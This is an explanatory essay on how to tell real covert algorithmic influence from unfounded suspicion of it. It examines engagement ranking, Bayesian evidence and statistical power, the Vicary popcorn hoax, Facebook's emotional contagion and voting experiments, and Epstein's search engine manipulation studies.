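# Telling real covert algorithmic influence apart from unfounded suspicion of it

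## Covert algorithmic influence and the two ways of being wrong about it

Covert algorithmic influence occurs when an automated system changes people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour, without their noticing, by selecting, ranking or wording what they see. These systems are mainly social media feeds, search engines, advertising systems and AI assistants. Critics have accused them of altering users' moods, radicalising viewers and deciding national elections, sometimes on good evidence and often on very little. An observer can be wrong in two ways. They can conclude that covert influence is at work when it is not, which is a false alarm, or that there is none when there is, which is a miss.

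Definitions of manipulation add further conditions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe it as hidden influence that someone exerts intentionally by exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns chatbots, describes it as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Covert influence in the broader sense need not be planned or harmful. A feed that made its users slightly more cheerful without their knowledge would count. Whether anyone planned the influence and whether it did harm are therefore open questions in each case.

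### How engagement ranking works

Most feeds sort posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a particular user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that a platform may care about advertising revenue or about users coming back next year, but has no good way of connecting those goals to the choice of a single post. Engagement gives it feedback on every post.

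A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to take each kind of action on each candidate, roughly by checking how similar users responded to similar posts. A formula combines these estimates into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments (for instance, to stop a single author from filling the feed).

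X, formerly Twitter, made its version public in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. In the documentation for a May update, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, from liking and replying to lingering on a post, blocking its author or reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones and push a post down.

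The weights in a ranking formula can determine which post comes first. Under the formula Facebook introduced in 2018, according to Narayanan, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of resharing it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking an angry political post and a 1% chance of resharing it. Counting only likes and reshares, the photo scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.13 and the political post scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.34, so the political post comes first. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The photo now scores about 0.10 and the political post 0.055, so the order flips, even though the user and the posts haven't changed and nothing in the formula refers to politics or anger.

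Such systems are rather bad at predicting what individuals will do. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and Narayanan argues that the power of ranking lies in its aggregate effect across millions of people. The order of posts still matters because few people reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

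### Five claims inside one accusation

An accusation such as "the algorithm swung the election" bundles five claims, each of which needs its own proof:

1. Intent: someone meant the system to influence people in this way.
2. Exposure: the system changed what people saw.
3. Effect: the change in exposure altered what people thought, felt or did.
4. Outcome: the alteration was large enough to change a result, such as who won.
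5. Unawareness: people did not notice.

Covert influence requires exposure, effect and unawareness. Intent and outcome come on top, and they are usually what makes the accusation newsworthy.

Claims about exposure and effect both depend on a counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have seen, thought or done without the system or with a different one. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether the absence of a recommender would mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Amplification means showing some content more often than a baseline would, so whether content is amplified depends on the baseline, which has to be stated. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement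 ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, compared with a feed in reverse chronological order. That is good evidence of an exposure effect, a change in what people are shown. Even a very lopsided count of posts cannot establish an attitude effect, which is a resulting change in opinions or feelings.

Intent is the claim people most readily infer from the others. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus, which seem intended to disgust people. They probably appear because so few people click on any advertisement that the system counts one as a success if one person in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity. The system doesn't record the disgust of everyone else. In another case, Black users complained that Netflix was choosing film thumbnails by race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for users'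 race. The users had grounds for a claim about exposure, but Netflix answered a claim about intent. They could both be right, since a system that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without anyone designing it to.

Arguments from profit have a similar gap. An AI system has an incentive to influence people, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. But the system may not act on that incentive, because it had too little data or training to find the strategy or because people are too hard to influence. "They make money from outrage" is therefore only a reason to investigate.

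The reverse inference, that innocent motives mean no influence, is just as wrong. In 2018 Facebook said it aimed to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands, but by Narayanan's account, content that provoked outrage gained reach instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that European legislators widened the Act's ban on manipulative techniques to also cover significant harm that nobody intended.

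A shift of half a percentage point in how people vote is nearly invisible in any individual, but it could decide a contest with a narrower margin if it ran in one direction and reached enough of the electorate. Neither proving an effect nor showing that it is small is therefore enough to establish whether it changed the result.

Asking people is an unreliable way to establish unawareness, as Carroll and colleagues point out. People may be mistaken about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them encourages them to say yes. Unawareness could also mean not knowing the ranking procedure, how the system was trained, or that a system is operating at all. Susser and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard, under which people are not conscious of the influence and could not easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. In public argument, people can also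 use unawareness to explain away missing evidence, since a successful hidden influence would leave nobody complaining. But the absence of complaints is equally consistent with there being no influence.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a given finding should move an observer:

P(real | evidence) = P(evidence | real) × P(real) / P(evidence)

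Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 accusations of covert influence are true, a prior probability of 10%. A good test that catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 80 true accusations and 45 false ones. A flagged accusation therefore has a 64% chance (80/125) of being true. That is much higher than 10%, but more than a third of the flagged accusations are false.

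The evidence might instead be screenshots of, say, a strange run of recommendations or a post that suddenly lost its audience. If such screenshots turned up in 90% of the real cases and 50% of the others, they would accompany 90 true accusations and 450 false ones. The probability that an accusation with screenshots is true would rise to only 17%.

| Evidence | How often it turns up if the influence is real | How often it turns up if it is not | Probability afterwards, starting from 10% |
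|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result from the good test | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Suggestive screenshots | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| No effect found, study with 30% power | 70% | 95% | 8% |
| No effect found, study with 80% power | 20% | 95% | 2% |

Screenshots appear with real influence more often than a positive test result does (90% against 80%), but they are much weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns, which is 16 to 1 for the test and less than 2 to 1 for the screenshots.

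One example is "shadowbanning", the colloquial term for a platform quietly showing someone's posts to fewer people. Reach varies enormously even without interference. On TikTok, according to figures that Narayanan cites, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one, so most creators should expect a sudden slump most of the time. Some of them wrongly conclude that the platform has suppressed them. But platforms do demote posts, and demotion is hard to see from outside. In Narayanan's simulation, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post made almost no difference to its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. A creator who sees only falling numbers cannot tell whether the platform demoted their posts or their reach fell without interference.

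The starting point also matters. Someone who starts out thinking the accusation is as likely as not will reach about 64% on the screenshots alone, a level the person who started at 10% reaches only after a positive result from a good test. Much of the disagreement over particular cases probably arises because the two sides started with different beliefs, even though they read the evidence in the same way.

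The lower half of the table concerns misses. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. When a study with 30% power finds nothing, the probability that the effect exists falls only from 10% to about 8%, because the study would miss a real effect 70% of the time. Readers can learn little from a finding of no effect unless they know how small an effect the study could have detected.

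### How many people a study needs

The smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably find is its minimum detectable effect. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another on the outcome. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered a rule simple enough to memorise. To compare the averages of two groups, with d as the difference in standard deviations, each group needs about

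n ≈ 16 / d²

people. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. As Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives it, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7. Turned round, the rule gives the minimum detectable effect as 4/√n. A study with 100 people per group can be expected to find a difference of 0.4 s.d., and one with 10,000 per group a difference of 0.04. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. An effect of 0.02 s.d. takes 40,000 per group.

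In a vote split near 50–50, an effect of 0.02 s.d. is a shift of one percentage point, because the standard deviation of an individual's choice is half of the whole scale. Plenty of elections are decided by less. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect only a shift of about six points or more. It would detect a one-point shift about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would give a false positive when there was no shift.

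A larger study can still miss some effects. The calculation assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other, and Narayanan notes that harm to a whole society breaks this assumption. If a ranking system damages public debate, both groups are affected, so comparing them will not reveal the damage. This problem is less severe in some study designs than in others.

### The cinema in Fort Lee

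The best-known false alarm about covert influence predates algorithmic feeds. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference on September 12, 1957. He announced that for six weeks that summer, a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, too briefly for anyone to read. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* gives the claimed sales increases as 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

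Congress and the Federal Communications Commission debated the technique, and the American networks banned it in June 1958. Vicary conceded only in 1962, to the trade paper *Advertising Age*, that the data were "too small to be meaningful" (quoted in Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a later study of subliminal advertising, says more bluntly that he admitted to fabricating the data. A projector that flashes unreadable slogans would have been strong evidence of intent, exposure and unawareness. But the claim that anyone bought more popcorn rested entirely on the worthless sales figures.

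The admission did not end the belief. Surveys cited in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* found that 62% of American adults think they are continually subject to subliminal messages. The admission also didn't show that such messages have no effect. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, put the correlation between subliminal messages and people's choices at around 0.06. This is equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, which by Lehr's rule takes about 1,100 people per group to detect. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* describes an experiment in which flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The same paper warns that it is hard to prove in such studies that the flashes stayed below the threshold of consciousness. Subliminal messages may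 well have a weak and conditional effect in the laboratory, but this doesn't support Vicary's numbers.

### Moral panics

Vicary's story fits the pattern of a moral panic, a concept the sociologist Stanley Cohen set out in 1972. As *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) summarises it, a person, group or thing comes to seem a threat to society's values. Stylised and stereotyped accounts of it spread, editors, politicians and religious leaders pronounce on it, and the concern eventually fades or drops out of sight.

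Orben, a psychologist, also offers an explanation for why new technologies keep setting this off. People start to worry about a technology, typically about its effect on children. Politicians benefit from taking up the worry, and they leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms everyone. Before they have a usable answer, another technology arrives and people worry about that instead. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and restrictive legislation followed, but adolescent aggression continued after the comics had gone.

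This history is a reason to give the next alarm a fairly low prior. How low is hard to say, because people tend to stop calling an alarm a panic once it has proved right, which skews the record. The word "panic" also describes how a society reacts, so calling an alarm a panic doesn't settle what the technology does. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study why adults see corrupting influences in technologies that were not around in their own youth, and they say explicitly that they make no claim about whether any of these technologies is harmful. A panic can also form around something real. The outcry over Facebook's 2018 ranking formula came with a whistleblower, testimony and a great many headlines, and the company's own documents showed that the formula had changed what people saw.

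Orben also sees a risk in waiting for better studies. Drawing on David Collingridge's work on the control of technology, she argues that by the time the evidence arrives, a technology may be so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. How much proof to demand before acting therefore depends partly on how much harm each kind of error would do.

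## Facebook's secret experiments on emotions and voting

James Vicary's test on a cinema audience produced only worthless figures, but in January 2012 Facebook ran a properly randomised test on 689,003 of its users without their knowledge. The aim was to find out whether emotions spread through the News Feed, so that people who see fewer cheerful posts from friends write less cheerfully themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

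For one week, software classified friends' posts by their wording. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group of users, the system left each positive post out of the feed with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For another group, it did the same with negative posts. The omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed.

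Each experimental group had its own control group, for which the system dropped a similar share of posts at random. The experiment needed separate controls because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%, so withholding positive posts removed more of the feed. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers compared the percentages of positive and negative words in what they wrote.

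### The effects and a probable misprint

Users' own posts shifted slightly away from the emotion Facebook withheld and towards the opposite one. Cohen's d measures the size of each shift in standard deviations.

| Posts withheld | Words in users' own posts | Change (percentage points) | t | d as printed | d recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
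| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The last column is for checking the printed effect sizes. The statistic t is an effect divided by its standard error. In a comparison of two equal groups with n people in total, the standard error is about 2/√n standard deviations, so d ≈ 2t/√n. Here n is about 310,000 and √n about 557. The formula is approximate because Kramer and colleagues gave more weight to users who lost more posts, but it reproduces three of the four sizes. It gives 0.01 for the fourth, so the printed 0.001 is probably a misprint. The paper also gives a P value below 0.003 for the last row, but a t of 2.19 corresponds to about 0.03.

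Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, later described the impact as the "minimal amount to statistically detect it", in a post quoted in Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014). That description fits only two of the four effects. By Lehr's rule, the smallest effect detectable with groups of 155,000 people is about 0.01 standard deviations. The shifts towards the opposite emotion are about that size, and the other two effects are twice as large.

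The largest change was in how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts produced 3.3% fewer words than their control group (z = −4.78), and users who saw fewer negative posts produced 0.3% fewer (z = −7.22). The larger drop has the weaker test statistic, which is odd for groups of similar size and may be another error. If the 3.3% figure is right, it is also the result with the clearest commercial value. *The Atlantic*'s "Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment" highlighted at the time that people with blander feeds wrote less.

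### What a word count can say about mood

The researchers measured users' emotions with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, software that only counts words, and did not ask users how they felt. Catholic Counselors' *Was Facebook Manipulating Us?* reproduces at length a critique by the psychologist John Grohol, who objected that the software's developers had built it for texts of at least 400 words, such as essays and therapy transcripts. It cannot recognise negation, so it scores "I am not happy" as positive because of the word "happy". Language Jones' *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design*, a linguist's critique, adds that the software misreads slang such as "sick" and "wicked".

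These errors make the measure noisy, but they are unlikely to have created the effect. Facebook assigned users at random, so people in both groups should have written "not happy" about equally often. Errors that both groups share tend to make a real difference harder to detect.

A more serious problem is that people can change what they write without feeling any different. Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, imagines a user who is about to post about a great day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has just died, and decides not to post. The user may feel no sadder and simply think the timing is bad. Yarkoni points out that the effects were so small that a few such cases would be enough to produce them.

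Later evidence supports this doubt. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. These reports did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, and the emotion words did not predict the reports. Ratings from human judges who read the same posts did consistently predict how people felt. In simulations with more and more observations, significant relationships between emotion words and reported feelings appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction.

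Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, noted that the design has a weakness, because withholding positive posts also raises the share of negative ones. For example, if a feed has 468 positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral posts, dropping half of the positive posts raises the negative share from 22% to 29%. (This assumes that no post is both positive and negative, and Kramer told Panger that he did not know how many were.) Users may therefore have written more negative words simply by copying the tone of their feeds. Panger's arithmetic suggests that mimicry could explain the shift towards the opposite emotion, although Kramer and colleagues had argued that it could not.

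The experiment showed that Facebook changed people's behaviour, in this case their choice of words, without their noticing. That is enough to count as covert influence, but it is weaker evidence that anyone's mood changed.

### One word in a thousand

The users wrote about 122 million words in the week, or roughly 197 each. The largest shift in wording was one fewer positive word per thousand, or a fifth of a word per person. At that rate, a user would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. Yarkoni compares the effect to a treatment that made American men a twentieth of an inch taller.

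Kramer and colleagues had already answered this criticism in their paper. They wrote that they had changed the feed only a little, and that people's emotions are hard to shift because so much else in daily life affects them. Their main point was that small effects add up. They estimated that even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Grohol quoted the same 0.001 to argue that the effect was a "statistical blip". Both sides were probably relying on the misprint. If the estimate was based on that figure, the corrected estimate would run into the millions.

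Totals like these can make almost any effect look large. If a billion people each wrote 197 words a week and lost one positive word per thousand written, about 200 million positive words would disappear every week, out of about 200 billion words. The total matters if the harms add up across people, or if the outcome has a threshold that a small push can cross. Neither seems likely when each person loses about a fifth of a word a week.

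The small average effect could still hide large effects on a few users. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everybody moved by that amount, or that 1% of users moved by two standard deviations and the rest did not move. The published averages cannot distinguish these cases. The second would be more worrying medically, but it seems unlikely after one week of mild filtering.

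### The scandal over consent

The public reaction in June 2014 was mostly about the study's ethics. The "Emotional Contagion" section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* reduces it to two complaints: participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. Both complaints would stand even if the study had had no effect on users' emotions.

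The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. But Facebook did not add permission for research on people to that policy until four months after the experiment ended, according to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*. Cornell University, where the two academic authors worked, had decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), concluded that Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

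Some researchers thought the outrage was misplaced. Meyer (2015), in *Clinical Research*, argued that testing a change on some users without their consent can be more ethical than imposing it on everyone on a hunch. Companies routinely do the latter with little protest. But Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory?*, thought that most users would care more about the secrecy than about the size of the effect, and that a practice isn't acceptable just because it is common.

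Much of the coverage confused the ethics of the experiment with the size of its effect. Slate, in a line that Yarkoni quotes, wrote that "Facebook intentionally made thousands upon thousands of people sad." Facebook did intend to change the feeds and see what happened, but its researchers had not shown that anyone became sad, and the change in wording they found was tiny. The covert influence was real, but readers who inferred a powerful effect from the seriousness of the ethical breach were mistaken.

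### The voting experiment

An earlier Facebook experiment had a smaller effect by the same measure, but on voting, which has more obvious consequences. On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested whether a message could get people to vote. Bond, Fariss and colleagues, including Kramer, reported the results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012).

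Facebook randomly divided all adult American users who logged in that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on users' own reports of whether they had voted.

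Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message (standard error 0.17, P = 0.02). The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. The faces also raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 points, about five times as much as they raised actual voting, so using clicks to measure turnout would have greatly overstated the effect.

The influence seems to have spread to people's close friends, identified by how often they interacted on Facebook. Each close friend who received the message with faces made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 60,000 additional votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, in total about 0.14% of the voting-age population. The indirect figure is less certain because the effect per friend was just outside the range expected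 from chance alone (−0.18 to 0.17 points), and the researchers multiplied it over millions of friendships. They also thought it plausible that some of this influence passed between friends face to face.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They had voting records for 15 million users, but only about 150,000 of these were in the group that saw neither the banner nor news of friends who had voted. In a simple comparison, turnout rose by 0.17 points, which could have been chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they estimated a rise of 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They estimated 270,000 extra votes in total, 90,000 of them direct.

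Both experiments were somewhat small for detecting effects of this size. Their standard errors imply minimum detectable effects of about 0.5 and 0.3 points, larger than the estimated effects, and significant results from underpowered studies tend to be exaggerated. Still, the results were similar in two elections, and a true effect of a few tenths of a point is plausible.

The 2012 effect is about 0.005 standard deviations, a quarter of the largest shift in the emotion experiment. But even a small effect can change the result of a close election. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. At 0.39 percentage points per person, a platform would need to show the message to about 138,000 supporters of one candidate, and to nobody on the other side, to bring out 537 extra voters.

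Facebook assigned people at random rather than selectively, and showed 98% of them the voting message with faces. Puschmann and Bozdag relay Jonathan Zittrain's further argument that a company able to persuade people to vote could also persuade them to vote for a particular candidate. The experiment does not support this, because nobody measured whether the message changed how anyone voted. Selective reminders could still tip a close race without changing anyone's opinion.

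It is also debatable how covert this influence was. Users could see a banner asking them to vote, unlike the missing posts in 2012. But they took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook ...*, and had no way of knowing that other people saw a different version. Reminders sent only to one side's supporters would look ordinary to everyone who received them.

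### Research after the outcry

Several researchers predicted that the attacks would lead companies to keep their experiments secret. Yarkoni expected Facebook to keep testing but stop publishing, and a 2014 comment in Nature was titled *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*. According to Financial Advisor's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*, the outcry "profoundly changed" Facebook's research operations and led to a formal review process.

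It is harder to establish whether Facebook also published less, since nobody knows what it would have published otherwise. Some later work looks cautious. *Once more with feeling*, a Facebook study of emotional posts, states that the researchers made no changes to any user's experience. This avoids the ethical complaint but gives up the random assignment that can show cause. The 2017 voting paper is a weak counterexample because its data came from 2012, before the scandal. The large Facebook and Instagram experiments around the 2020 election are a better one, although their participants had agreed to take part.

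No platform appears to have published a repeat of the emotion experiment, and studies with other designs have had mixed results. Researchers including Kramer used rainfall as a natural experiment in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, published a few months before the scandal. Rain in one city changed the tone of posts there and of posts by friends in dry cities. In a 2017 conference poster, *When It Rains, It Poors*, Leboeuf, Linden-Andersen and colleagues replaced the word counter with human coders and found contagion for negative content but not for positive.

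*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) compares social media users who had just encountered a news feed with similar users who had not. Expressions of depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose sharply after the first exposure, then eased and stabilised. This is more worrying than a change of one word in a thousand, but the researchers matched users instead of assigning them at random, so people may have turned to the news because something was already troubling them. The measure is again the language of their posts.

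*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes burying internal research as perhaps the simplest and least detectable way for an industry to hold back evidence. A published record full of small effects is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it could look much the same if companies had found larger effects and not published them. This possibility is a reason for outsiders to demand access to the data, but it is not evidence that Facebook ever found a larger effect on its users' emotions.

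## Google's search rankings and spam filter

The best-known evidence that Google could sway elections comes from an imitation of its search engine, whereas Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of real users. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson built the imitation, called Kadoodle, to test whether the order of search results can change how people intend to vote. Their 2015 paper on what they named the search engine manipulation effect describes five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

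### Five experiments with an imitation search engine

Participants read about the candidates and chose one to vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. Then they chose again. The four American experiments used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because few Americans would have an opinion about it. The fifth experiment used undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election.

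Everyone had access to the same web pages, and only the order varied. In the American experiments, one group saw results ranked from the most favourable to Gillard to the most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. People spent most of their time on the first page of results, so those in the biased groups read mainly one side. In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing result up to third or fourth place. In India, three groups each saw rankings that favoured a different candidate, and there was no neutral group.

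Epstein and Robertson summarised the results as "vote manipulation power" (VMP). If x people in the biased groups chose the favoured candidate before searching and x′ did so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment, 8 people in the pro-Gillard group started out choosing Gillard and 23 in the pro-Abbott group started out choosing Abbott, for a total of 31. After the search the numbers were 22 and 24, for a total of 46. The VMP is the increase divided by the starting total, which is 15/31, or 48.4%. The net gain was 15 people out of 68, or 22%, so the VMP doesn't mean that 48% of people changed their votes.

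| Experiment | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Net gain as a share of the biased groups | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no disguise | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
| 2. San Diego, mild disguise | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, stronger disguise | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| 4. US online sample, stronger disguise | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
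| 5. India, real election | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% | 99.5% |

The Indian result is the most relevant to elections, and it is by far the smallest. Participants there knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign. In the large American experiment, too, the VMP was only about half as high among people who said they were familiar with the candidates (19%, compared with 39% among the others).

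The paper's headline claim is a shift of "20% or more", but the Indian result is smaller. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had reacted against the rankings. That figure is correct if these people first supported the favoured candidate and then switched away, because x falls from 728 to 672 while x′ stays at 805, and (805 − 672)/672 is 19.8%. But removing everyone who switched away from the favoured candidate produces a positive result even when the rankings have no effect. If 56 people had switched away and another 56 had switched to that candidate by chance, the same deletion would have given a VMP of 8%.

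The last column probably undercounts the people who noticed the bias. The researchers never asked about bias because they didn't want to plant the idea. They counted people as aware only if they reported that something about the rankings had bothered them and then described bias in their own words, and they acknowledged that this probably missed some. Noticing the bias did not clearly protect people from it. In the fourth experiment, the VMP was 45% among the 120 people who noticed and 36% among the rest. A later paper from Epstein's group, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, describes the people who noticed as shifting further, but the 95% confidence interval for them runs from 32% to 58%, so the two groups may not differ.

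Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiments are good evidence that a heavily biased ranking can change stated preferences within minutes, mostly without people noticing. They are not evidence about the rankings Google actually produces.

### From a laboratory effect to millions of votes

Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-person race as

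W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of these are undecided, split evenly between the candidates. A VMP of 25% adds 10 people to the 40 who already favour the chosen candidate. Each of them also costs the opponent a vote, so the margin moves by 20 votes, or 2%. With the Indian VMP it would move by about 0.85%. Some elections are closer than that, so the conditional claim is reasonable: a dominant search engine that ranked results this way might tip a close race.

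Press coverage soon made this sound like a plan. Addady (2015), in *Researchers claim that Google could ‘rig the 2016 election’*, told Fortune readers that Google had the power to do so. After the election, Epstein estimated that biased results had shifted between 2.6 and 10.4 million votes to Hillary Clinton. In 2019 President Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated" up to 16 million votes.

*Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), a PolitiFact fact-check, describes how Epstein's team reached the estimate. They recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and recorded their election-related searches over the 25 days up to the vote. Crowdworkers rated the search results for bias and found that, on average, they favoured Clinton. According to The Daily Signal, the team converted this bias into a number of votes with a formula based on the 2015 experiments.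 Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computational journalism researcher, told Kruzel that the paper gave too little information for anyone to check the calculation.

A rough check is still possible. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016. Using the shares from the example above, 11 million would have been online and undecided. If all of them had seen rankings as lopsided as those in the Indian experiment, about 600,000 would have switched, moving the margin by 1.2 million votes. That is less than half of Epstein's lowest estimate. For that estimate to be right, there would have to be many more undecided voters or a much stronger effect than he found in the only real election he tested.

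The estimate also rests on four assumptions that the experiments did not test:

- Google's results favoured one side, compared with a defensible baseline.
- Undecided voters used Google to choose between candidates, and read the results much as the participants did.
- The change in their preferences lasted until they voted.
- News, advertising, campaigns and friends did not cancel it out.

The baseline is the hardest of these to settle. The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) reports on a later study in which Epstein tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three Californian congressional districts. Mainstream newspapers dominated Google's results, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed conservative sites such as Breitbart. Epstein projected that Google's choice of sources had won the Democrats 35,455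 votes, and argued that Breitbart should have ranked higher because of its large readership. Safiya Noble, who studies search engines at UCLA, objected to treating well-resourced newsrooms and "propaganda outlets" as two sides that a search engine should balance. The same results page is biased if the baseline is web traffic or Bing's rankings, but may be fair if the baseline is journalistic quality. It can also lean one way because most of the pages that match the query do.

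In the online American experiment, 86% of participants had used a search engine to look up political candidates. That makes the assumption plausible, though looking up a candidate is different from choosing one based on the results. Ramesh Srinivasan, another UCLA researcher, doubted that many undecided voters choose candidates that way.

Epstein and Robertson conceded that the effect might be temporary, but they expected repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, reports larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content. In a real campaign, however, voters are also repeatedly exposed to other information.

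### Google's denial and Epstein's monitoring project

Kruzel quotes Google's answer that it has "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee in December 2018 that the company had looked into Epstein's findings and considered his methods flawed. The quoted answer denies intent but leaves open whether a ranking designed for other purposes favours one side.

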